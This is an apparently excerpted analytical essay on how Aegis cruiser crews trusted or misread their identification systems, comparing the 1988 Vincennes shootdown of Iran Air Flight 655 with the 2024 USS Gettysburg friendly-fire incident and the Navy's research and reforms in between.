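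The warning and the instruction conflict, because the more often IFF fails on friendly aircraft, the weaker a missing reply is as evidence that a contact is hostile. Suppose one contact in ten is hostile and 90% of hostile contacts give no friendly reply. If 40% of friends also fail to reply, a silent contact has a 20% chance of being hostile. If faulty equipment raises that 40% to 70%, the chance falls to 12.5%. An officer who believes Howard's warning should therefore be less sure that a silent contact is hostile.

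The instruction can still make sense because a ship has so much to lose. If there is a 12.5% chance that the contact is hostile, firing does less expected harm than holding fire when letting an attacker through is more than seven times as bad as shooting down a friend. A captain might well decide that letting through a missile that could kill hundreds of sailors is that much worse than shooting down a friendly jet. The comparison changes completely if the silent contact could be an airliner.

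Howard thus expressed both doubt about the equipment and a readiness to fire. In signal detection theory, the advice to bring in more units improves a crew's ability to tell friend from foe, while the instruction for when time is short lowers the amount of evidence the crew needs to treat a contact as hostile. Even after the crew assumes a contact is hostile, someone must still authorize the shot.

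According to Eyer, a similar presumption still applied in the Red Sea in 2024. Ships defending a strike group under air attack had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly." A crew under that rule could be very skeptical of Aegis and still shoot down a friendly aircraft, because doubt about a contact's identity was a reason to fire.

### How skeptical are Aegis crews?

The public evidence that the Navy has a culture of skepticism toward Aegis is thin. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy favors human decisions over automated ones, citing mainly the number of qualified sailors who take part in identification and passages from Howard's manual. That manual is a general guide to running a department, published three years after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, so it can't show what the Navy had taught the Vincennes crew.

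Kahn and her co-authors also quote Howard urging officers to keep training "until actions become almost second nature." They read this as putting responsibility on the watchstanders, but it could support the opposite view, because the Army's investigators criticized Patriot training for relying on drills that sound similar.

Montgomery offers more direct evidence, from interviews with Aegis operators, but cites only one named interview to support the claim that they distrust the system. The officer interviewed was well placed to know, because he had taught air defense at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers and had run the combat systems on an Aegis destroyer. Montgomery was also arguing that the military should trust such machines more, and operators' distrust supports that argument.

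The Navy's insistence on human approval is also weak evidence that crews distrusted Aegis. A captain who thought Aegis was nearly perfect might still insist on approving each shot, because the law and the Navy hold the captain responsible and because one mistake in peacetime could start a war.

Even if the distrust is widespread, Montgomery attributes only some of it to crews knowing the radar's limits, which helps them decide when to be careful. The rest comes from crews not understanding how the doctrine statements interact, and a crew that doubts Aegis for that reason may also doubt it when it is right.

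## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner that its own system tracked correctly?

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at what its crew believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing on its way to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. Aegis had recorded the climb correctly throughout. Few of the crew's mistakes came from distrusting Aegis, even though their belief that the aircraft was descending contradicted its data.

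The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's computers, which recorded the tracks and many of the buttons operators pressed. The tapes could not show what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their displays.

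### Seven minutes

That morning, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and one of them fired toward Vincennes's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers took his ship north at high speed with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. At 10:13 Iranian time, the two ships opened fire on the gunboats. Flight 655 took off toward the fight four minutes later. Distances below are in nautical miles.

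- **10:17:** The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, 27 minutes late. Vincennes detected it 47 miles away.
- **10:20:** The identification supervisor reported a military IFF code associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's forward gun jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other gun threw books and loose equipment around the combat information center.
- **10:21:** Vincennes told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that it would fire on an approaching F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first.
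- **10:22:** The aircraft passed the 20-mile point. Rogers held fire, partly because nobody had detected radar emissions from it.
- **10:23:45:** At about 15 miles, the reports reaching Rogers stopped matching the recorded altitude. Soon afterward he heard that the aircraft was descending.
- **10:24:05:** Rogers turned the firing key. The missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, 8 miles from the ship.

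Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The table compares what the tapes recorded with what he heard.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported to Rogers |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode 3, code 6760, throughout | Mode 2, code 1100, which Iranian F-14s used |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Descending as it came close |
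| Speed | Rising gradually, then steady at about 380 knots | Increasing |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its center | Off its route and apparently moving into an attack position |

### A code from the wrong aircraft

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The identification supervisor was using a separate IFF indicator, which read replies from a selected area. He selected the airliner's track as it took off, but the area did not move with the track, so for almost 90 seconds the indicator kept reading replies from around the airport as the airliner flew away. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, so a parked military aircraft's reply could have reached the ship.

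Fogarty could not identify the aircraft that had sent the code. His explanation is still convincing, because the main Aegis computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks, never recorded Mode 2 from Flight 655, and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode 2 equipment.

The tactical information coordinator checked the Mode 2 report by challenging the track again, and got only a Mode 3 reply. The Mode 2 report was the only sensor evidence that pointed specifically to an F-14, so the crew should have trusted it less when they could not reproduce it. The Mode 3 reply didn't prove that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3.

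The identification supervisor also looked through the airline schedule and missed the flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account from the Navy's history office, blames the darkness of the room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The time zones still cause confusion. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a paper on the conflicting accounts, puts the shootdown at about 10:54 local time, while other accounts say 10:24 or 9:54.

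A successful schedule check could have greatly helped the crew identify the track. Fogarty's list shows six numbered civilian flights out of Bandar Abbas that Sunday, and Flight 655 was the only one due before 12:40. Even without the schedule, an airliner was a likely explanation for a new track, because F-14s had flown only one patrol a day from the airport over the previous eight days. But the gun battle made an attack more likely than on an ordinary morning, because Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle with American forces in April.

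### A climb reported as a descent

The false reports of descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, whose own console displayed the correct altitude. Three other crew members supported his reports, though they may have been repeating what they heard. The coordinator had decided that the gunboats were distracting his superiors from the aircraft, so he announced updates whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

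Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings ended. Drawing on their analysis, he suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning he had unconsciously distorted information to fit a story he already believed. The story was easy to believe because the ship had received warnings of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the crew had just heard about the military code.

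The finding is plausible but tentative. Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role", and nobody could test what the coordinator had perceived. Scenario fulfillment differs from automation bias because the coordinator favored an expected scenario over the machine's output.

Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or read out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. The range was in fact falling. Faulty memory later added to the confusion. One operator recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet when the missiles hit, but the airliner didn't fall to that altitude until 33 seconds later.

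Cox offers another explanation, a mix-up of track numbers. Vincennes first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the frigate USS Sides. 4474 soon belonged to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the data link. But his timeline shows that someone on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when the jet was flying at 448 knots, and two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about that speed. The mix-up may have contributed, but it can't explain the last reports of descent, because 4474 had already dropped out of the system.

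### Did Aegis identify the aircraft as civilian?

The investigation found only that Aegis had recorded data consistent with a civilian flight, although some accounts say that it tracked the airliner correctly. The task force's orders initially classified any track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". An operator on Vincennes then tagged the airliner's track "F-14" on the large screens. Anyone who looked up to check the identification would have seen the crew's mistake displayed as part of the system's picture.

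Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". A person still had to identify the aircraft by combining its code, climb and route. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. That is a fair judgment, because Rogers would not have had the two most threatening reports, but the data could not have proved the aircraft harmless.

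### Warnings that an airliner might not hear

Rogers also treated the aircraft's silence as evidence that it was hostile. Fogarty counted nine radio warnings from Vincennes, five of them on a military distress frequency. The task force had told arriving ships in a briefing that on this frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft." If neither was expected to answer, silence there did little to distinguish a fighter from an airliner.

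The other warnings went out on the international distress frequency. The pilot was probably not listening to it, because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. Even if he heard the warnings, he might not have known they were for him, because they gave a course, speed and position but not his transponder code. The ship had only one radio suitable for talking to civilian controllers, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour. Vincennes also aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which can make a fighter turn away, but airliners don't normally carry equipment that detects it.

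Obeying a warning could be dangerous too. In June, a British Airways pilot followed another American warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with a second civilian aircraft.

### What the Stark attack taught captains

In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. Stark's captain had not defended his ship, and the Navy forced him out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement. Under these rules, as Crowe summarized them, captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships.

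The rules still required positive identification before a captain declared an aircraft hostile, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. That exception left much to the captain's judgment. A supplementary order to captains read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Another passage, written before the Stark attack, warned that a suicide attacker might use a civilian aircraft and behave normally until the last moment. Even good evidence that a flight was civilian would not fully reassure a captain who took this warning seriously.

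The Stark attack made holding fire seem more dangerous for the crew and for the captain's career. The F-14 label also made a mistaken shot seem less serious. If wrongly shooting down a fighter is one-twentieth as bad as letting an attacker hit the ship, then under the firing rule given earlier, a captain should fire when the chance of an attack exceeds about 5%. If wrongly shooting down an airliner is as bad as a hit on the ship, the threshold rises to 50%. These ratios are invented, but they illustrate how a wrong identification could affect the decision twice, by making an attack seem more likely and by hiding how many people a mistaken shot would kill.

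Rogers could have fired earlier. He let the aircraft come well inside 20 miles, although intelligence reports said some Iranian missiles had a range of up to 13 miles. The attack on USS Stark may have made him more willing to fire, but he still accepted some risk by waiting.

### Who was blamed and who was cleared?

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by Navy personnel. He concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that Less had been right to agree, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near a battle. He also said Aegis had performed excellently.

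General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, supported Rogers but was harder on the officer who advised him on air defense. That officer had told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending, without checking the altitude on his own console. He later testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the people reporting it. Crist thought the officer's final report might have been pivotal.

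Crowe thought the errors mattered less. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have been an assumed enemy, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also thought the reports of descent probably did not settle the decision. He held Iran mainly responsible because he believed it had started the surface fight.

Crowe's argument shifts blame from the crew to the rules. If an airliner climbing inside its airway would have looked threatening enough to shoot even to a crew that read its instruments correctly, then the Navy's rules gave captains a poor way to protect civilians. His argument also depends on Rogers being unable to wait safely any longer, but correct altitude reports would have given Rogers a reason to wait.

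Crist had given one officer an administrative censure. A separate Department of Defense release of the report, with the officer's name blacked out, shows that Crowe recommended dropping the censure. He argued that such a letter was meant to be private and that publicity had made that impossible. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered Crist to withdraw the letter. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit.

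### Did Rogers create his own emergency?

Critics of Rogers argue that the investigators focused too much on the last few minutes before the shootdown. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, Rogers had been steaming at top speed for half an hour and had crossed into Iranian waters at about 10:10. He received permission to fire at 10:11, and the gunboats turned toward him only at 10:12. If so, he had chosen the fight that left him too little time to study the aircraft.

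The article also quotes Commander David Carlson, captain of USS Sides that day. He knew that Vincennes had come so close to an Iranian warship in June that his predecessor protested and headquarters told Rogers to back off. Carlson's crew called Vincennes "Robocruiser".

Some of this evidence comes from people who were already critical of Rogers, so it may exaggerate his recklessness. The ship's position is better established. Fogarty's full report confirms that Vincennes entered Iranian waters, though the version first released to the public omitted this and Rogers continued to deny it. The rules allowed a captain to pursue attackers there only while they remained an imminent threat. Fogarty thought Rogers had applied the rules correctly, but Cox writes that he violated standing orders and that Less did not know where the ship was. The critics' timeline makes Fogarty's view hard to accept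 and undermines Crowe's claim that Iran was mainly to blame.

### Under-trust, or a failure to look?

Most of those involved misread the correct Aegis altitude, forgot it or relied on someone else's report of it. This looks like under-trust, but nobody in the investigation is recorded as saying that the altitude was wrong. The crew also trusted the IFF indicator too much, without checking where it was pointed. A general instruction to trust the ship's equipment more would have addressed the neglect of the altitude data but not the excessive trust in the IFF indicator.

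Rogers's way of organizing the watch made errors harder to catch. For the Gulf, he had moved his most trusted air defense officer to a seat beside him and also made that officer responsible for radio reports to headquarters. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying, took over as the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator. Fogarty found that the new coordinator was largely acting as a console operator, and that the more junior tactical information coordinator had stepped in to lead. During the engagement, the new coordinator repeatedly pressed buttons in an order the system rejected.

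One officer saw the aircraft climbing slowly and told Rogers and the air defense adviser that it was possibly commercial. Rogers acknowledged him, but the investigation describes no follow-up. The officer's warning was close to what the Navy now calls forceful backup, but one quiet objection could not outweigh confident reports of an F-14.

On the way to the Gulf, the crew had practiced against 17 attacking aircraft amid other traffic. They told friend from foe mainly by Mode 4 replies, which could not help them recognize an airliner. Fogarty recommended that future exercises include target drones that fly like airliners and use airliners' codes.

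### Correct data on a poor display

The ship's displays explain the shootdown more than distrust of the system does. The four large screens in front of the senior officers could not show altitude as it changed. An officer had to read it from a smaller panel, which showed the current altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. One large screen also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so a plane flying within the airway could look off course.

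After trying a mock-up of the system, Crowe recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that vital information be separated from the rest. Fogarty recommended making the IFF indicator follow the selected track. Calling the performance of Aegis excellent is odd given these recommendations. The sensors worked well, but the crew relied on the whole system to understand what the aircraft was doing. Ding (2024) argues that the way such systems' software was developed set their users up to fail.

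Still, a better screen might not have been enough. The officer advising Rogers could have caught the error with one glance at his panel, where the altitude of more than 12,000 feet did not fit what he was hearing. The crew of Sides saw that the aircraft was climbing, even with less advanced equipment.

### Rochlin's case against the institution

In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Rochlin (1990) argued that the Navy should have investigated how Rogers came to hear things so far from the truth, instead of whether he was justified given what he had heard. Rochlin, a Berkeley researcher who had studied operations aboard American aircraft carriers, did not accept stress as an excuse. He wrote that confusion is normal in battle, so a warship that can't cope with it has failed as a weapons system even if every component works.

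Rochlin distinguished between management, in which people expect uncertainty and keep correcting their picture of events, and control, in which they fit events into a model prepared in advance. He thought Aegis and the crew's training encouraged control. Vincennes was so valuable and expensive that its captain may also have felt more threatened than the captain of a simpler ship. Rochlin suggested that the shootdown might never have happened without Aegis.

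His main evidence is the comparison with Sides, about 18 miles away. He wrote that Sides had identified the aircraft as civilian in "precisely the same circumstances", which overstates the similarity, because the aircraft was heading toward Vincennes and Sides was not in a gunfight. Carlson's own account also differs from Rochlin's and Cox's, in that he did not conclude that the aircraft was an airliner. He accepted the F-14 label from Vincennes but judged the aircraft no threat, because it was climbing, fairly slow and emitting no radar signals, and because he knew of no F-14 attack on a ship. Some of his crew recognized the civilian code, but he learned of it only after Vincennes had fired its missiles.

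Carlson's judgment shows that a captain could believe the mistaken identification and still decide correctly if he looked at the aircraft's behavior. Rogers might have done the same with accurate reports, though he would have been judging an aircraft that was flying toward him.

The argument that Aegis itself caused the shootdown is weaker. In April 1988, USS Wainwright, an older cruiser without Aegis, fired on an Iranian fighter that ignored warnings and kept approaching. A crew with simpler equipment could have fired on Flight 655 for the same reasons.

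The evidence better supports a narrower version of the institutional argument, that the Navy's superiors relied on the ship's technology to make a dangerous deployment safer. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser as the best protection against Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles. According to Cox, the Defense Secretary sent Vincennes over the objection of the Navy's top admiral. The ship left on short notice and missed two of the usual exercises for the region. Fogarty acknowledged that the Navy had designed its tools for identifying aircraft mainly for the open ocean. Crowe acknowledged that operating close to an airfield could severely reduce the advantages of Aegis. The cruiser may well have been the right defense against Silkworms without being good at recognizing airliners.

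Confidence in Aegis also weakened two outside checks on Rogers. Less had no usable live data link and could not verify the report of an F-14. Fogarty found that Less agreed to the shot partly because he trusted Rogers and the capability of Aegis. Carlson had a data link, and the aircraft looked harmless to him. He wondered why Rogers was about to fire, but he thought of the cruiser's Aegis system and its intelligence team and told himself, "He must know something I don't know." Both men assumed that a ship with such good sensors had a good picture of the aircraft, but the reports they received from Vincennes were its crew's interpretation.

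## What did the Navy change after Vincennes, and why did USS Gettysburg fire on its own aircraft?

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected, and the other missed by about 100 feet. In 1988, the Vincennes crew had failed to make good use of the information they had, and the Navy then studied how crews could use their information better. But much of the information that would have identified the jets never reached the Gettysburg crew's screens, and they didn't realize it was missing.

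### Research on decisions under stress

The remedies that investigators proposed after the Vincennes shootdown included changes to equipment, such as a large screen showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy also started a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which a laboratory in San Diego and a training center in Orlando ran together. They wanted to design displays that suited the way officers actually make decisions, and to train teams to keep cooperating under pressure.

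The researchers built a simulated combat information center where they could vary the number and ambiguity of the contacts a team had to handle and degrade individual sensors. In an early study, they recorded what each person did in ten team responses to simulated air attacks. They sorted the errors by cause, using an accident investigation method, to work out what a better display would need to do. Ten responses can reveal common mistakes but are too few to measure how often each one happens.

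The display they designed had six parts. On ordinary consoles, an officer had to piece together a contact's altitude, speed, IFF replies and history from separate readouts. The new display combined such data into summaries. The design drew on "naturalistic" research, which studies how experienced people make decisions in realistic conditions. They often recognize a situation as a familiar kind instead of comparing options one by one. Recognition is fast, but it can be wrong, as it was when the Vincennes crew believed they were under attack, so the display also had to give officers an accurate picture of the situation.

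The company Alphatech ran an experiment on ways to teach teams to adapt to stress. Other researchers built a self-paced trainer for use aboard ships, where budget and staff cuts had moved more of the training. It needed little help from instructors, which made it easier to use at sea, but a sailor practicing alone can't learn much about contradicting a superior.

After seven years of the program, Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* set out plans to test the display and the training together. This was sensible because separate tests can't show whether a better display makes some training unnecessary or whether crews need new training to use it well.

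Both lines of research addressed the 1988 failure, in which a crew misused good data. But if the IFF equipment has failed and the display doesn't show the failure, a clearer summary makes the wrong answer easier to read. The Navy could practice for this with the simulator's degraded sensors, but a failure that nobody on watch knows about is the hardest kind to practice for.

### A cruiser away from its carrier

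Gettysburg commanded air defense for the Truman's strike group. It had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), but its crew had little practice working with the carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships on the East Coast cut a planned ten-day exercise for the group to two days. Air Force Times reported that a strike group official told investigators the group never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

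Published figures for the ships' time together seem to conflict, but they measure different things:

- In the 45 days before the accident, Gettysburg operated with the group on seven, or about 15%.
- Over a longer part of the deployment, Gettysburg and the carrier spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart.
- In the first three months, Gettysburg was with the group on 23% of the days when the carrier flew aircraft.

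The third figure is the most revealing, because a cruiser's crew learns what returning jets look like on its screens only when jets are flying nearby, and Gettysburg missed more than three-quarters of the days when they were. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis that quotes the Navy's investigation at length, provides the figure.

The carrier entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and Gettysburg followed on 18 December. Air Force Times puts the carrier's arrival ten days before the accident, but the passage Shukla quotes from the investigation puts it seven days before. The cruiser had only a few days to settle in before the group first struck the Houthis in Yemen.

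Gettysburg took no part in planning that strike. Members of the carrier's air wing couldn't remember anyone from the air defense command attending the main briefing. According to Shukla, the cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters, the zones that fighters and ships would share, and the distances at which one would hand a target to the other. The Aviationist reports that members of the watch team did not understand when the strike would happen or how the aircraft would return.

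### The night of 21 December

The list below uses Yemen's time, which is three hours ahead of the Zulu (Greenwich) time in the Navy's records. It follows Shukla's chronology, except that the time when Link 16 returned comes from Air Force Times. Link 16 is the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identifications.

- **7:49 p.m.:** Fighters took off to defend the group.
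- **9:15 p.m.:** Gettysburg lost Link 16. Two minutes later, the strike aircraft launched.
- **9:21 p.m.:** An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane reported three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away.
- **11:03 p.m.:** The strike aircraft reported releasing their weapons and started back. The Hawkeye tracked eight more threats.
- **Just after midnight:** Link 16 returned. Two ships each fired at an incoming missile.
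- **12:51 a.m.:** The last of the strike aircraft landed. Some defending fighters, refueling jets and the Hawkeye stayed up.
- **2:23 a.m.:** Gettysburg detected two tracks coming toward it.
- **2:24 a.m.:** The cruiser announced that it was engaging the first track and fired. It fired at the second about 40 seconds later.

Air Force Times puts both launches between 2:25 and 2:26. TWZ gives the time as shortly before 2 a.m., which doesn't match the Zulu times in either account. In its first statement, quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Central Command said only that the incident happened in the early morning of 22 December.

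The first jet had been refueling other aircraft, including the jet behind it. It was flying at 300 knots, descending through 2,000 feet, and had already checked in with the carrier to land. Its crew watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone. They ejected after the missile turned toward them.

The crew of the second jet, five nautical miles behind, saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot accelerated and turned, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Shukla attributes the miss to the pilot's maneuvers, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile deactivated before impact.

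Gettysburg's helicopter was approaching the deck when the cruiser fired the first missile. Nobody had warned the aircrew, and the flash overwhelmed their night-vision goggles. The cruiser then fired the second missile while the helicopter was still nearby.

### Why did the jets look like missiles?

The watch team believed the two jets were anti-ship cruise missiles, like those the Houthis had fired earlier that night. Gettysburg had several ways to recognize friendly aircraft, but almost all of them were working badly.

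| Source of evidence | What it should have provided | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from each jet | Repeated failures, unknown to the new watch |
| Link 16 | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | About three hours without a connection, plus a fault affecting these reports |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability | One track built from several ships' and aircraft's radars | Known faults before the deployment |
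| Gettysburg's radar | A continuous track of each returning jet | Reduced coverage while the helicopter landed |
| E-2D Hawkeye | A view from a second radar | A radar malfunction |
| Flight plan | A list of aircraft still in the air | Too little detail, and a late change |

The IFF faults were the worst. In the week before the accident, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 failures a day in Mode 5, the encrypted military form. Five more failures and resets followed in the last five hours. The ship didn't report them to the strike group, although standing orders required every ship to have fully working IFF, a requirement that can make failures awkward to report.

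TWZ reports that the display sometimes showed old IFF replies, omitted Mode 5 or failed to match replies to the right track. These faults are harder to notice than a blank screen because an operator can still see IFF data and assume it is current.

Both missiles launched, so the automatic check for a valid Mode 5 reply did not protect either jet.

Eyer wrote in Station HYPO, before the Navy released its findings, that the Cooperative Engagement Capability was down and that a working one would have ruled out the mistake. The second claim is too strong. The network would have given the crew a better track, but a crew can still assign the wrong identity to a good track, as the Vincennes crew did.

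The radar gap may have mattered for a similar reason. An aircraft that has been on the screen since it left its patrol station has a track history linking it to the carrier. If it appears only when full coverage returns, it can look like a newly launched missile.

### Expecting the data to be there

The combat information center changed shifts while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times, the new operators didn't know that IFF was malfunctioning, so they saw the F/A-18s as unknown contacts. Air Force Times reported that the investigation attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

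A missing friendly reply suggests a contact is hostile only if the equipment would have shown a reply from a friend. To illustrate how much the state of the equipment matters, using invented figures, suppose one contact in ten is hostile, no enemy missile gives a friendly reply, and working IFF fails to recognize one friendly jet in 20.

| State of the IFF equipment | Friendly jets that appear silent | Chance that a silent contact is hostile |
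|---|---|---|
| Working | 5% | 69% |
| Down half the time | 53% | 17% |
| Down | 100% | 10% |

An operator who assumes that IFF is working would think the silent contact is probably hostile. If IFF is down, the silence adds no information, and the contact is still nine times as likely to be friendly as hostile. An operator who knew that IFF was down could recognize this without being any better at reading the screen.

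The watch team also believed, with some basis, that all friendly aircraft had landed, since the last strike aircraft had been back aboard for an hour and a half. But the Houthis had responded sooner than expected, and commanders had reassigned some strike jets to defend the group. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, knew about the reassignment. He told investigators that it had surprised him and that he had called his superiors about it.

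This belief was even more misleading than the one about IFF. If no friendly aircraft are flying, anything heading for the carrier must be an enemy or a false contact, whatever the sensors show. The two mistakes also seemed to confirm each other, because a crew that thought the jets had landed would expect no friendly replies and would take the lack of replies as a sign that they were right.

The anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical action officer and the captain all took part in deciding to fire on the two jets, and none of the published accounts describes an automatic launch. Requiring human approval did not prevent over-trust, because the people giving it relied on an incomplete picture. In the terms Kahn and her colleagues use, this was closest to an error of omission. The system did not mark the jets as friends, and the crew took the missing mark as evidence that they were not friendly.

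Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Maritime Executive's *USN Incident Reports on Truman’s Deployment Cite Preventable Errors* (2025) makes the same point in very similar words, so it may not be independent confirmation.

Several watchstanders told investigators that IFF had failed often during the deployment, but a person can know that a system is unreliable and still depend on it during a failure. General skepticism would have helped only if it had led the new watch to ask whether IFF was working before relying on it. The old watch could have told them at the handover, and a warning on the display could have alerted everyone.

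Over-trust also can't explain the whole decision. Eyer described a rule to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly, which favored firing however much the crew trusted the system. Under that rule, a jet's safety depended on the equipment that was failing.

According to The Washington Times, the investigation found that the crew had "multiple data points" that should have shown them the aircraft were friendly. These presumably included the first jet's speed and height, since most anti-ship cruise missiles fly faster than 300 knots and much closer to the water. In the Vincennes shootdown, the aircraft's behavior was also more reliable evidence than its label.

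### Nearly five minutes without an order

Somebody else in the strike group could have objected before each shot. The cruiser announced its first engagement over the radio, and the battle watch captain, who acted for the admiral, could have canceled it under command by negation. Fighter controllers and others on the carrier knew that jets were coming in to land.

According to Air Force Times, the group's lawyer was the first on the admiral's staff to notice that something was badly wrong, after seeing friendly symbols on what others had called a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might have fired on friendly aircraft, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or break off the engagement.

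Most of that delay came after the damage was done. The cruiser fired its second missile about 40 seconds after the first, so an officer who needed a minute to understand the situation would have been too late to prevent the second launch. A quick order might still have stopped that missile in flight. It would also have protected a third F/A-18, which Gettysburg tracked as a target but did not fire on.

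TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This doesn't contradict the finding about the battle watch captain, because a warning on a busy circuit differs from an order from the officer in charge. The investigation concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

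Investigators also found that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They blamed a lack of forceful backup, which is the duty to challenge a wrong decision. The cruiser's new watch didn't know about the IFF fault, but the group could still have had enough information because it was spread among different people. The previous watch had experienced the IFF failures, the carrier's crew knew who was landing, and the captain knew that the plan had changed, but no one put these facts together in time.

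Forceful backup depends on somebody noticing a contradiction. Even a brave sailor who shares the captain's false belief that all the jets have landed will see no reason to object. It also helps to know the people on the other end of the radio, and these two crews had barely worked together. The investigators linked poor communication to a lack of cohesion and joint training.

Shukla instead concludes that command by negation suits conditions in which every sensor and link works, and that a central authority should tighten control when they don't. The first claim is persuasive, since officers can't veto a mistake they can't see. The second is doubtful here, because the headquarters had enough information to intervene and stayed silent. Shukla's case for central control also serves as an argument in an Indian debate about whether the army or the air force should control low-altitude airspace.

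### One captain, or the whole fleet?

The Navy's 152-page investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent." It found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it. The investigators acknowledged that some of the earlier decisions that put him in that position were beyond his control, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shot.

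The Gettysburg investigators held Hodges to a stricter standard than Fogarty had applied to Captain Rogers in 1988. Fogarty judged Rogers mainly by what others had told him, and so excused a decision based on false reports. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges by all the information available to him, and held that he could have understood and addressed the faults in his equipment and the weaknesses of his watch.

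That standard gives captains a reason to find out what errors their systems make, which is useful if over-trust is the problem. But it is hard on Hodges in one respect, because the Navy had sent him into combat with known faults in his ship's identification and networking equipment and a crew with little practice with the carrier.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ say the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. In the Navy, "relieved" can simply mean that another officer took over, and Eyer also writes that the Navy did not fire Hodges. Officials said they had taken action against all the operators involved but refused to make it public, so it is impossible to tell whether the punishments matched how the report spread the blame.

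In an unusual admission, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote in the investigation, "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. He added that an accurate assessment of the group's equipment and skill would have encouraged "a questioning attitude" and better support. Gettysburg had faulty IFF and a crew that was new to the group and did not know the carrier's routines well. Each problem may have looked tolerable separately, because a ship can manage with either one alone.

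### What has the Navy fixed?

After the accident, the strike group sharply reduced its flying and adopted more restrictive air defense procedures, according to Shukla. Like the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot in 2003, this was a quick way to protect aircraft, but it also reduced fighting power.

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, TWZ reported. The IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, so other crews had probably been working with some of the same weaknesses. A Navy officer said the service was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software faults.

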